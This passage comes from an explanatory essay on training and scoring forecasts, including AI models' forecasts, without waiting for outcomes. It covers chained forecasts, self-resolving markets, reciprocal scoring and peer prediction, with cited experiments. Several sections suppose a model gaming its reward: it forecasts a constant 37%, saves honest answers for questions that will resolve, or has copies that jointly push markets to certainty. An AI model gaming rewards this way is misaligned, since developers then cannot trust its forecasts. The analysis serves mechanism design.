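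The bias starts much smaller under the log score than under squared error, even though it grows exponentially there. With b at 0.02, twelve steps raise a 1% forecast to 13% under squared error and to about 1.3% under the log score. The comparison depends on the scale of the two rewards, since doubling the squared-error reward would halve its bias.

Arun expects training to correct such biases, because each one causes a mismatch with the next forecast and reduces the model's reward. A longer chain has more steps where bias can enter and where training can remove it. Whether training removes bias as fast as it enters depends on how strong the bias is and how efficiently the model learns. A one-point bias produces only a weak training signal.

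### Training all the links at once

If a model forecasts a ten-year question every quarter and each forecast is scored against the next, the first 39 rewards measure only whether the forecasts agree with one another. Only the fortieth compares a forecast with the outcome, so for almost ten years the rewards give the developer no evidence that the forecasts are right.

She can shorten the wait by using questions at different stages. In the last quarter of 2026, some existing questions have three months left, others six months, and so on up to ten years, so that quarter alone provides training data for every link.

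| Time left at the start of the quarter | Training target at the end of the quarter |
|---|---|
| 3 months | The outcome |
| 6 months | The model's forecast with 3 months left |
| 9 months | The model's forecast with 6 months left |
| … | … |
| 10 years | The model's forecast with 9 years and 9 months left |

The developer first trains the three-month forecasts on real outcomes. The improved model then makes new three-month forecasts, which become the targets for the six-month ones, and so on down the table. Sutton recommends working backwards like this when the data is already stored, because the outcomes then influence every earlier forecast in a single pass. In the opposite order, each pass would carry the outcomes' influence back by only one forecast.

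Actuaries similarly estimate life expectancy by combining this year's death rates at every age, instead of following this year's babies for a century. The estimate is accurate if those rates stay the same throughout the babies' lives, but too low if medicine improves.

Chaining forecasts from one quarter relies on the same assumption, that a question with three months left in 2036 will behave like one with three months left in 2026. If AI greatly speeds up research in between, the model will underestimate how much can happen in the later years. For the Mars question, it could learn to forecast a rise in the yearly chance from 5% to 15% only if questions about other technologies had shown similar rises as those technologies matured.

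All the data also comes from the same three months, so one surprise, such as a pandemic, can affect every link. The developer would need data from many quarters to average out such shocks, but collecting it would still take far less time than waiting ten years for each ten-year forecast to resolve.

### When no outcome ever comes

If a model's forecasts are scored only against its later forecasts and never against the outcome, it can score perfectly by forecasting 37% every quarter, whatever the news. An honest forecaster scores worse because her forecasts change with the news. If she is at 50% now and the next quarter's news will move her to either 25% or 75%, her squared error will be 0.0625. The constant forecasts are an *uninformative equilibrium*, meaning that none of them carries any information, but changing one of them alone only lowers its score. Arun therefore treats the final comparison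 with the actual outcome as essential.

Not every question needs an outcome, since honest forecasting is still the best strategy when outcomes are missing at random. But if the model can recognise the questions nobody will ever answer, it can give constant forecasts on those and honest forecasts on the rest.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, propose using a model's later forecasts even for questions without clear resolution rules, such as whether ChatGPT has had a positive impact on English education. A model has more evidence on this in 2026 than it had in 2023, so its later judgment could improve its earlier one. But nothing in the training checks the later judgment, so any settled view the model has of educational technology will carry over into the forecasts trained on it.

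They also suggest treating a later forecast close to 0% or 100% as an approximate outcome. This could bring back the bias toward early answers, because after two years only the 98 of the 1,000 questions that have resolved Yes would have forecasts near either extreme. To avoid this, the developer has to include the forecasts of 34% as well.

A related question that resolves early can provide a partial check. Tereick's *Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts* gives the example of whether an AI will have superhuman abilities on a broad range of tasks within 50 years, with a short-term substitute of whether an AI will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five years. AI has since reached that standard, so forecasts on the short question can already be scored. To apply that result to the long question, a forecaster must estimate how likely broad superhuman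 abilities are *given* the medal, and that estimate can't be checked early.

### Experiments on later forecasts

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on its own later forecasts or on later market prices. The closest evidence comes from a simulation and from training on current prices.

Lee and colleagues simulated markets for an event with one intermediate stage, such as a test before a space launch. They compared three estimates of the event's original probability: the average price at the start, the average price after the test, and the share of events that happened. With few events, the starting price was the most accurate because individual outcomes are noisy. With many events, the share that happened was the most accurate, because averaging removed the noise in outcomes but not the biases in market prices. With a moderate number of events, the price after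 the test was sometimes the most accurate, especially when traders had misjudged the test's chance of success.

If this applies to real forecasts, later forecasts would be most useful for kinds of events that happen too rarely to provide many outcomes. But real prices have their own faults. Xu and colleagues list thin trading, herding and mistakes by traders, and a model could learn any of these along with the useful information.

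Levy's experiment with current Polymarket prices shows that a language model can learn from another forecast. Levy trained small Qwen models on 512 markets and measured them with a log score (higher is better) that used the market price in place of the outcome. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from −1.66 to −0.42, while the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.62. These scores measure agreement with the market, so they don't show that the small model predicted events better.

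When Levy trained models on final outcomes instead, the models gave 50% on every question. Levy also ran a simpler test, treating the answers to school mathematics problems as probabilities and training a model on either the exact number or a single random Yes or No, with Yes drawn at that probability. The model gave the right answer about 75% of the time when trained on exact numbers and about 65% when trained on random outcomes, which was slightly worse than when it was rewarded only for using the correct format.

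Both comparisons probably understate how well training on outcomes works. Levy's training divided the rewards by their standard deviation, which removes the incentive for honest forecasts. Levy accepts in an October 2026 note that this weakens the outcome-based results. The real-world comparison also used different questions and a different source of evidence.

Ye and colleagues already have most of what they need for a direct test, because AlphaBet forecasts each event on several dates. They could train a second copy with the next forecast as the target, using the outcome only for the last date, and compare it with the original on new questions. Because the outcomes are known, they could also measure how much bias builds up along the chain. Their events last weeks or months, so a good result would support a chain of a few links, but a chain of 40 would still need its own test.

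## Can a market pay traders without learning the outcome?

A model scored against its own later forecasts has to wait for them, but in a prediction market somebody else may make the next forecast within minutes. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) propose a market that pays traders by comparing their forecasts with the market's last one, so it never needs the outcome. They prove that honest forecasting can be each trader's best choice if the others are honest too. The proof depends on later traders having independent evidence, which copies of one language model may lack.

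### Paying each trader for the improvement

In the best-known prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. The economist Robin Hanson designed a market that works as a sequence of forecasts. The organiser publishes a starting forecast, and each trader replaces the current forecast with her own. When the question resolves, each trader receives the score of her forecast minus the score of the one she replaced.

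Suppose the organiser starts the forecast at 50% and pays $100 for each unit of log score. Ana raises the forecast to 60%, Ben raises it to 80%, and Cleo lowers it to 70%.

| Trader | Change in forecast | Dollars if the event happens | Dollars if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% to 60% | 18.2 | −22.3 |
| Ben | 60% to 80% | 28.8 | −69.3 |
| Cleo | 80% to 70% | −13.4 | 40.5 |
| Organiser's total payment | 50% to 70% | 33.6 | −51.1 |

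Cleo can't change the score of Ben's forecast, so under a strictly proper rule she does best by reporting her belief. If she believes 70%, she expects to gain about $2.80 by replacing his forecast with hers. The organiser's total payment depends only on the first and last forecasts, because the scores in between cancel out. Starting from 50%, the organiser can't lose more than $69.30, however many people trade.

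Traders who can forecast more than once may have a reason to hide what they know. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) gives the example of an expert who gets one clue on Sunday and another on Tuesday, while the public gets one on Monday. Every clue misses the true number by the same unknown amount, above or below it with equal chance, so two different clues reveal the answer exactly. If the expert reveals her Sunday clue, the public has a 50% chance of working out the answer on Monday, whereas if she keeps quiet, she has a 75% chance of being able to announce it herself on Tuesday. One of Ban's remedies is to shrink the scores of later forecasts, so that the expert loses more by waiting than she gains.

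### What a ten-year wait does to the price

Ordinary markets pay only after the question resolves, and traders' money is usually locked up until then. At 4% interest, $1 in ten years is worth about 68 cents today. A contract that pays $1 in ten years if an event happens is therefore worth about 54 cents today (0.80 × 68) to someone who believes the event has an 80% chance.

The price can still be higher than 54 cents. The opposite contract, which pays if the event doesn't happen, is worth about 14 cents to the same person. The two contracts together cost $1, so she will buy the opposite one only if the first costs at least 86 cents. At any price between 54 and 86 cents, she is better off leaving her money in the bank, even if she is sure the price is wrong.

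Prices of long-dated contracts also tend to drift toward 50 cents, because the cheaper side of a bet ties up less money. If a contract worth 20 cents sells for 18, its buyers can expect an 11% return. If it sells for 22, people betting against it can expect only about 2.5%, so they have less reason to correct the price. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) credits this explanation to a 2012 paper by Antweiler and cites a 2013 study by Page and Clemen of 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade. In that study, more than 100 days before a market ended, prices of 20 and 80 cents were off by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points.

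For months in 2025, Polymarket traders could spend about 96 cents on a contract that would pay $1 if Jesus Christ did not return that year. Buyers may have wanted a return of about 4% for locking up their money, rather than believing there was a 4% chance of the Second Coming. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) uses near-certain contracts like this one to estimate the return that traders demand, with averages of 3% to 7% a year depending on the method. Such contracts were more underpriced the further away the payment was, and correcting for the demanded return removed 48% to 88% of this pattern. Some of the estimated return may reflect real doubt about the outcomes, which the method can't fully separate from the return demanded for waiting. The correction also did little for overall accuracy, improving the Brier score only from 0.107 to 0.106 for contracts more than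 180 days from payment.

Prices can also be wrong for reasons other than the wait. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) studied more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi, a US exchange. Prices became more accurate as markets neared their close, but cheap contracts won far less often than their buyers needed to break even.

Platforms now pay interest to offset the cost of tying up money in a contract. Kalshi introduced a rate of 4.05% on cash and open positions in October 2024, and its help page listed a variable rate of 3.50% in March 2026. Polymarket offers a variable 4% on selected markets. If a platform and a bank both pay 4%, the ten-year contract is again worth 80 cents to someone who thinks the event has an 80% chance of happening. But the platforms pay interest on a position's current value, so a trader earns less interest if the price falls.

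Few long-dated markets have resolved since these payments began, so Maresca simulated such markets with ten copies of GPT-5.2 as traders. The event's true probability was 5% or 95%, and each trader privately saw the results of 200 random draws with that probability. Traders could put their remaining money into a safe investment or a riskier one that resembled the stock market.

| | Event in 4 days, no interest | Event in 2 years, no interest | Event in 2 years, with interest |
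|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in the market at the end | 75% | 17% | 62% |

The longer wait drove most of the money out of the market but added less than one percentage point to the error. Antweiler's theory, adapted to this experiment, predicted an increase of about six points. Maresca suggests that much of the error in real long-dated markets comes from traders having less information, but the simulation held the amount of information constant. The result might not hold for human traders or for waits much longer than two years.

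Developers who train a model on prices from long-running markets should therefore correct for interest where they can, or the model will learn the discount along with the forecast. Even a market without this distortion can't pay traders for a question that never resolves.

### Settling on the last forecast

Srinivasan and colleagues keep Hanson's payment for improvement but replace the outcome with a forecast. Their market works as follows:

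1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, combines them with her own evidence, and makes one forecast.
2. After each forecast, the market ends with a small fixed probability.
3. The last forecast becomes the reference forecast, and every trader except the final few is paid for moving the market closer to it.
4. The final few traders, k of them, receive a flat fee whatever they forecast.

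If a trader changes the forecast from q₀ to q and the last forecast is r, her payment is

r × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) × ln[(1 − q) / (1 − q₀)].

Ana receives her expected payment under the log score, using the last forecast as the probability that the event happened. If dozens of traders followed her and the market ended at 90%, she would receive 0.9 × 18.2 − 0.1 × 22.3, or about $14.

The last traders get a flat fee because they could too easily influence the final forecast, which determines the pay of the earlier, scored traders. The market ends at random so that traders don't know whether they are near the end. A trader who knew she was last would know that her fee was fixed and would have no reason to forecast carefully. Suppose the organiser wants about 100 scored traders and 45 with flat fees. She can end the market with probability 1/145 after each forecast. Every trader then has a 27%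 chance of the flat fee and a 73% chance of being scored, so even the trader who turns out to be last has a reason to forecast honestly.

An organiser could pay people sooner by comparing each trader's forecast with the one made, say, ten places later. But traders could then alternate between 0% and 100%, so that each reverses the forecast before hers, matches the one ten places later, and earns an unlimited payment. Srinivasan and colleagues prefer a single last forecast partly because it limits the organiser's cost.

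Their proof needs five assumptions:

- Traders are rational, update their beliefs correctly and care only about their average payment, and they all know this about one another.
- They share a *common prior*, meaning that they agree on how likely the event was before anyone saw evidence, and on how likely each piece of evidence is if the event will happen or if it won't.
- Different evidence leads to different forecasts, so later traders can work out what an honest trader saw.
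- Their evidence is independent given the truth. Two pollsters who question separate random samples of voters come close to this, but two readers of the same article don't.
- Every trader brings at least a minimum amount of information, and nobody's evidence is conclusive.

Under these assumptions, honest forecasting is an equilibrium if k is large enough. With a smaller k, a trader might gain by lying, but Srinivasan and colleagues can calculate an upper limit on the gain.

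Honest reporting is an equilibrium, but so is everyone repeating the same forecast. Repeating a forecast doesn't improve it, so in this uninformative equilibrium every scored trader after the first earns zero. Traders can expect to earn more when they are all honest, which makes the uninformative equilibrium less attractive but doesn't rule it out.

### Two ways to profit from a wrong forecast

A trader earns the most by matching the expected last forecast, which may differ from her own belief. Suppose the starting forecast is 50% and each trader has a clue that is right 70% of the time. Ana's clue points to Yes, so she believes 70%. If the organiser scored her against one other trader who couldn't see her forecast, that trader would report either 70% or 30%, depending on his own clue. Ana expects his forecast to average about 53%, so that is her best report. It is closer to 50% than her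 belief is because the other trader doesn't have her evidence.

Letting later traders see Ana's forecast removes this problem. If they believe her and forecast honestly, she expects the last forecast to equal her own on average, for the same reason that a chain of honest forecasts from a model leads back to the event's probability. An organiser who wants to keep the forecasts hidden can instead compare two separate markets. The drift then disappears as the other market collects more independent evidence, because that evidence moves its last forecast toward the truth.

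But once later traders can see Ana's forecast, she can mislead them. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a market at 50% where the first trader's evidence can support either 49% or 99%. Suppose it supports 49%, and the next trader knows almost nothing. If the first trader reports 49%, the next trader stays close to it, and the first trader's log score against that forecast is −0.693. If she reports 99%, the next trader believes her and also says about 99%, which raises her score to −0.055. The scoring rule gives a higher score for agreement near certainty than for agreement near 50%. The same convex curve gives a forecaster a reason to influence the event itself, but here she only has to influence another forecast.

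Later independent evidence protects against this too. In Ana's market, reporting a No clue as a Yes clue multiplies the later traders' odds by about 5.4. But if 45 more traders arrive, their correct clues will outnumber their wrong ones by 18 on average. A lead of 18 puts the odds above four million to one, so a factor of 5.4 makes no practical difference. Ana's lie matters only in the rare case that the later clues are almost evenly split.

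### How many later traders are enough

Srinivasan and colleagues prove a limit on how far a false report can move the trader's expectation of the last forecast away from her honest belief. For Yes-or-No clues that are right with probability a, followed by k independent clues of the same quality, the distortion is at most

¼ × [a / (1 − a) − (1 − a) / a] × [2√(a(1 − a))]ᵏ.

If the clues are right 70% of the time, this is 0.476 × 0.9165ᵏ. It falls by about 8% with each extra trader and drops below one percentage point at k = 45. The number of traders needed depends heavily on how accurate the clues are.

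| How often each clue is right | Later traders needed to keep the distortion under one point |
|---|---|
| 55% | 461 |
| 60% | 149 |
| 70% | 45 |
| 80% | 21 |
| 90% | 11 |

When the distortion is one point, a trader can gain little by lying. If the market is at 50% and pays $100 per unit of log score, a trader whose clue implies a probability of 70% expects to earn about $8.20 from an honest forecast. Another bound in the paper limits the extra profit from any lie to about 90 cents.

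A separate theorem in the paper shows that six later traders, far fewer than 45, are enough to make honesty strictly the best choice in this example. Ana's clue can only be Yes or No, so her only believable lie is a big one, which loses her a lot if later evidence contradicts it. Real evidence comes in finer shades, and a trader might profit by exaggerating slightly. Each time the gap between neighbouring shades halves, the theorem requires about 16 more traders, if the clues are otherwise as informative.

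A developer could run 145 copies of a model in an afternoon, ask them about Mars in December 2026, and have a reward for each forecast the same day. But the last forecast would reflect only what the copies knew that day, whereas the outcome could show that the whole group had been wrong. A self-resolving market rewards a trader for helping the group pool its current beliefs, including any mistake that everyone shares.

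### When the traders are copies of one model

*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) points out that the market may not reward honesty when traders start from different priors. This problem is more likely with a group of different models than with copies of one model, which fit the common-prior assumption unusually well because they all learned from the same text.

Copies are much less likely to meet the assumption of independent evidence. If 45 copies read the same article, their forecasts may differ slightly, but they have roughly one clue between them. With a single later clue that is right 70% of the time, the limit on the distortion is 44 percentage points instead of 1. The first copy could then exaggerate, and the others would have little evidence with which to correct the forecast.

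A developer can help by giving each copy different evidence. In Maresca's simulation, every copy of GPT-5.2 had its own random draws, and the final price in the short markets came within two points of the true probability on average. The copies could pool their separate evidence, but they could also trade repeatedly and their pay depended on the outcome, so the experiment doesn't show that they would stay honest if the last forecast determined their pay. Separate evidence is harder to arrange with news, because many articles repeat the same few reports. Even with different articles, copies may make the same mistakes in interpreting them.

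*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) studies uniformity among AI traders in markets that use Hanson's rule. Every trader is a copy of Llama 3.1 8B. Some copies are instructed to find the truth and bet on it, and others to find it and bet against it. The paper attributes the traders' uniformity to preference optimization, the training that fits a model's answers to people's preferences. The markets use questions with known answers, so they don't test self-resolution either.

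In equilibrium, no trader gains by changing her forecast alone, but training changes all the copies together because they share parameters. If the scored traders finish at the same forecast as the market, their combined payment depends only on that forecast and the starting one. From a start of 50%, it is about $8 if the market ends at 70% and $69 if it ends at 100%. Copies with little evidence would therefore earn the most as a group by all moving to certainty, and rewarding them for their combined payment would encourage this. Rewarding each copy only for its own payment should weaken the incentive, but the theorem doesn't cover what happens when all the copies learn at once.

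Copies that exchange written arguments as well as numbers would have more ways to influence the last forecast. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, argues that a paid adviser should not influence the reference she is scored against, for example by choosing which later report is used or by writing the summary that its author reads. If the reference can differ by up to ε from one that her report can't affect, the advantage of reporting honestly can shrink by up to 2Lε, where L is the range of possible payments. With a range of $100 and an ε of one percentage point, that is up to $2. Larger rewards don't help, because they raise the profit from manipulation in the same proportion. Della Penna suggests using some reports to inform the decision and others to score the advisers, then swapping the roles.

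### Trials, and a market that settles on evidence

No trial of a self-resolving market, with people or with models, appears to have been published. Srinivasan and colleagues call such tests the most important next step. Lehmann's review of more than 25 methods for rewarding honest reports without knowing the truth found little evidence that they work, most of it weak. He blames their complexity, since an incentive can't influence people who don't understand it. A self-resolving market is easier to understand, because traders need to know only that their pay depends on how much closer they move the forecast to the final one. The proof that honesty pays is harder to explain, and people who don't believe it may try to guess what the others will say.

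The last trader's influence is also a practical concern, because one careless forecast can change everyone's pay. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore recommend averaging several late forecasts. If anyone can join, one person might also enter under several names and try to supply both an early forecast and a late one that agrees with it. A developer who runs all the copies herself can prevent this.

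*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes settling the market on the evidence traders submit instead of on the last trader's forecast. Traders can submit forecasts, evidence or both, and the market closes when it has collected a set number of pieces. A random draw then decides the answer, and the side with more evidence has better odds. In the paper's main example, traders bet on which language model is best at a task, and the evidence consists of test questions with answers. A language model checks the submissions, and traders can stake money to dispute its decisions.

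Traders could try to influence the draw by holding back evidence that hurts their side. Hossain and colleagues prove that the gain from doing this can be kept small, but their proof relies on the checking process to handle fabricated evidence.

Such a market is better suited to comparing language models than to forecasting an event in 2036. Its traders forecast the result of the draw, which depends partly on a setting called the *temperature* that controls how strongly the draw favours the side with more evidence. Suppose 60% of the evidence supports Yes and 40% supports No. At a temperature of 0.1, the draw has an 88% chance of giving Yes; at a temperature of 1, the chance is 55%. An honest trader would report 88% or 55%, depending on the organiser's setting, even if she thought the event itself had a 20% chance.

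## Can human forecasters be scored against one another?

In a self-resolving market, each trader sees the earlier forecasts before making her own. An organiser can instead collect everyone's forecasts separately and score each one against the others, which researchers call *peer prediction*. Most peer prediction methods were designed for questions where checking the answers takes a lot of work, such as how good a student's essay is, but some also work with forecasts.

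The simplest way to score forecasters against one another is to reward two people when their answers match. In 2004, von Ahn and Dabbish built a computer game that works this way: two players see the same picture and earn points for labelling it with the same word. Lehmann points out that a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species. Similarly, a forecaster scored this way has a reason to ignore a fact that others missed.

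### Predicting a skilled panel

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying forecasters for predicting the median forecast of a skilled group. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two teams. Each forecaster earns more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median.

Suppose three forecasters predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and each wins a prize only if all three give the same number. They could answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Agreeing on any of these numbers is an equilibrium, because anyone who departs from the shared answer loses the prize. But if one forecaster always does the serious modelling and the other two know that somebody will, they can win only by all answering 500 million.

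That argument depends on a prize awarded only if everyone agrees. Under the two-team rule, one careful forecaster can't move the median of a team with a dozen lazy ones. The organiser therefore needs most of each team to work hard and to expect the same of the other team.

Even hard-working forecasters may have a reason to shade their answers toward 50% if they are scored by squared error against another team's median, as a trader does when she is scored against someone who can't see her forecast. Suppose an event starts at 50% and each forecaster has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. If the other team is large and honest, its median will be 70% if the event is going to happen and 30% if it isn't. A forecaster who believes the event is 70% likely therefore expects a median of 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30%, or 58%, and gets her best expected score by reporting that. If the others reason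 the same way, they report 58% or 42%, and her best report falls to 53%. Repeating this reasoning leads everyone to report 50%, the probability they started with.

Discussion within teams can prevent this. If the other team's members pool their clues before forecasting, their median will be close to the truth, and her best report is again 70%. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely, though for a different reason. They imagine a forecaster who has read a useful article in an obscure language. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But the article will change the median only if whoever finds it convinces the rest.

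Two friends on opposite teams could also cheat by agreeing on a number in advance. The proposed remedies are to keep team membership anonymous and to use more than two teams.

### The 2021 experiment

Karger and colleagues tested the idea in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online. The participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 vaccinations, share prices, oil prices and the weather. For each quantity, they gave a middle estimate and four other points of a probability distribution.

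The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group competed for five $100 prizes for the best Brier scores. Another competed for the same prizes by trying to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, five people won $100 by lottery. The table also includes the 17 superforecasters, who competed on Brier scores. It gives each group's median error in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower is better.

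| Group | People | Error of the middle estimate | Error of all five estimates | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Brier score | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

Reciprocal scoring and the Brier score both clearly improved on the lottery. They did not differ significantly from each other on the main measure, the median estimate (p = 0.40), but that doesn't prove they work equally well. Comparing means instead, reciprocal scoring did worse by 0.06, with a margin of error of about 0.13, which is large next to the Brier group's 0.18 lead over the lottery.

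Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than the Brier score on the measure that used all five estimates (p = 0.03). This measure adds up the squared distances between each estimate and the outcome, so the score is best when all five are the same. It penalises people for honestly giving a wide range, which makes the small difference hard to interpret.

Every question resolved within a month, which is the main limitation for long-range forecasting. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy on such questions, so a participant who tried to predict their median was also trying to predict the outcome. Nobody has a comparable record on questions about 2050.

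Lehmann also notes that the participants were predicting a separate panel rather than one another. They probably considered the panel better informed than themselves, and its prizes depended on what happened. The experiment therefore doesn't show how two teams behave when each earns money only by predicting the other. Lehmann suspects that skilled forecasters might also be better at colluding.

### Questions that no outcome can settle

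Reciprocal scoring could be most valuable for questions about a policy's effects. Ordinary conditional forecasts can mislead on these questions. For example, a forecaster may expect more deaths if the government requires masks, but only because governments require masks when a pandemic is bad. Karger and colleagues instead asked how many deaths there would be if a policy began immediately and everything else stayed the same. No outcome can settle such a question, but forecasts can still be scored against another team's median.

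In their second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimated American COVID-19 deaths under 11 separate policies and two combinations of policies. The teams reached fairly similar medians. The method can therefore produce a ranking of policies, but the teams' agreement is weak evidence that the ranking is right. In *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a 2021 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared the ranking with what he considered the best scientific paper on the subject. He found the order roughly reasonable, but added that a match wouldn't impress him much, since forecasters could find the same paper and repeat its results. If both teams did that, they would also match each other and earn high scores, whether or not the paper was right.

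Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the method for long-range scenarios, alongside ordinary scoring for questions that do resolve. They argue that it would be worthwhile even if it improved forecasts only one to five years ahead. There is some further evidence for a similar method, which scores people against a combination of everyone's forecasts. Lehmann describes a 2025 study of unlikely events by Atanasov and colleagues, in which scoring people this way improved accuracy about as much as using the Brier score did.

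### Rewarding agreement beyond chance

People who all answer No to every question always agree, so any payment for agreement alone rewards them. *Correlated agreement*, a method that Victor Shnayder and colleagues published in 2016, removes this reward by using several questions. For Yes-or-No answers, it works as follows:

1. Pick a question that two people both answered, and give the first person a point if their answers match.
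2. Pick one other question that she answered and a different one that the second person answered.
3. Take the point away if those two answers match.

Two forecasters are rewarded only for agreeing more often than they would by chance, as measured by their agreement on unrelated questions. Suppose 20% of the events happen and each forecaster's answer is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two honest forecasters then agree on the same question 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Each says Yes to 32% of the questions, so they agree on different questions 56% of the time (0.32² + 0.68²).

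| What everyone does | Agreement on the same question | Agreement on different questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers honestly | 68% | 56% | 0.12 |
| Always says No | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Honest people earn the most of the three groups. If the organiser rewarded only agreement on the same question, people who always said No would earn 1 and honest people would earn 0.68.

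Scoring probabilities by agreement takes an extra step, because two forecasters rarely give exactly the same number. Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, divided the scale from 0% to 100% into ten bands. They used data from an earlier forecasting tournament to find which pairs of bands occurred together more often than expected by chance, and counted those pairs as agreement, so the score can't distinguish a forecast of 72% from one of 78%. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants calibrated probabilities, especially near 0% and 100%, since 1% and 9%, for example, fall in the same band.

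### A week of daily payments

Mandal and colleagues tried the method in October 2018 on 891 online workers. The workers forecast 18 events in sport, politics, the economy and entertainment, such as whether Bitcoin would trade above $6,500 on the following Saturday. They could update their forecasts for seven days. The researchers compared four payment schemes, each designed to pay about the same on average.

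| Payment scheme | Workers | Mean score of final forecasts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier reward after the outcome | 207 | 0.725 |
| Peer score, paid daily | 220 | 0.720 |
| Brier reward, plus a daily rank based on the peer score | 238 | 0.726 |
| Half Brier reward, half daily peer score | 226 | 0.717 |

Workers who were paid for their peer scores returned more often and changed their forecasts more than those who waited for the outcome. Workers told only their rank returned less often overall, though the 75 most active among them changed their forecasts more.

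The extra activity didn't improve the forecasts. The four groups' mean scores did not differ significantly, and a worker who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.75, more than any group's average. On the easier questions, the two schemes that paid for peer scores did worse under some methods of combining the forecasts. Mandal and colleagues suggest that daily payments encouraged people to change forecasts that needed no change.

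They expect the scheme with daily ranks to do best over longer periods, because feedback keeps people engaged. Lehmann calls this conjecture dubious and argues that a one-week study has nothing to do with long-term forecasting. He also goes too far in concluding from the low scores that the workers had no foresight. The simple average of each group's forecasts scored between 0.79 and 0.81, so the workers collectively knew something, though many were individually overconfident.

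Lehmann also objects that the workers were scored against forecasts from a tournament whose participants had a reason to be honest. Mandal and colleagues say they instead averaged each worker's score over pairings with 100 other users, and used the tournament data to decide which forecasts counted as agreement and to set the level of payment.

Results were more encouraging in *Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014), where peer prediction performed about as well as prediction markets on an online platform for forecasts and opinion polls.

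### Correcting for a reference answer's errors

A forecast can also be scored against an answer that is sometimes wrong, provided the organiser knows how often. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, and the reference answer is wrong 20% of the time, whether the true answer is Yes or No. The reference answer will be Yes with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%. Under an ordinary Brier score, her best report is therefore 62% rather than 70%.

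*Surrogate scoring rules*, which Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, adapted from machine learning, correct the score instead of the forecast. Let S₁ be the score that a forecast would get if the event happened, and S₀ the score if it didn't. Let e₁ be the chance that the reference says No when the truth is Yes, and e₀ the chance that it says Yes when the truth is No. The forecaster receives

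- [(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the reference says Yes, and
- [(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if it says No.

With the reward 1 − (p − y)², a forecast of 70% scores 0.91 if the outcome is Yes (S₁) and 0.51 if it is No (S₀). If both error rates are 20%, the forecaster receives (0.8 × 0.91 − 0.2 × 0.51) / 0.6 ≈ 1.043 when the reference answer is Yes and (0.8 × 0.51 − 0.2 × 0.91) / 0.6 ≈ 0.377 when it is No.

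| Truth | Chance the reference says Yes | Chance it says No | Average corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 1.043 + 0.2 × 0.377 = 0.91 |
| No | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 1.043 + 0.8 × 0.377 = 0.51 |

The averages equal the scores she would have received against the truth. This holds for any forecast and any strictly proper scoring rule, so honest reporting is again her best strategy.

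The correction makes scores noisier. Her two possible scores are 0.67 apart instead of 0.40. If the event's true probability is 70%, the variance is about three times as large, so an organiser needs about three times as many questions to measure her accuracy equally well. With error rates of 40%, the organiser needs about 30 times as many. If the two error rates add up to 100%, the reference carries no information and the formula divides by zero.

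### Finding the error rates without the truth

For unresolved questions, the reference has to come from other forecasters. Liu and Chen pick one of them at random and draw a Yes or No, using her forecast as the probability of Yes. They then estimate the reference's error rates from how often forecasters agree.

Suppose 60% of a large set of events will happen, and each reference answer is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. A randomly chosen answer is then Yes 56% of the time. Two answers to the same question are both Yes 40% of the time (0.6 × 0.8² + 0.4 × 0.2²), and three are all Yes 31% of the time. An organiser who observes these three percentages can calculate the error rates and the share of events that will happen.

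Agreement alone doesn't show her whether more than half of the events will happen, so she needs that one fact from outside. The same three percentages would appear if only 40% of the events were going to happen and everyone reported the opposite of what they believed.

If everyone always says Yes, the estimated error rates add up to 100%, and the organiser pays nothing. If the others' reports carry information, honesty is a forecaster's best strategy even when the others are not fully honest. This is a stronger guarantee than a truthful equilibrium, in which honesty is best only if the others are honest too. But the guarantee requires many questions and many people, and each person must use the same strategy on every question.

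The guarantee also depends on forecasters making independent mistakes. If they all make the same mistakes, they will always agree, and an organiser who knows only that most events will happen will estimate error rates of zero. The corrected score then rewards anyone who shares those mistakes. This is a particular problem for long-range questions, because forecasters in 2026 all lack the same knowledge of the next ten years and will tend to be wrong about 2036 in the same way.

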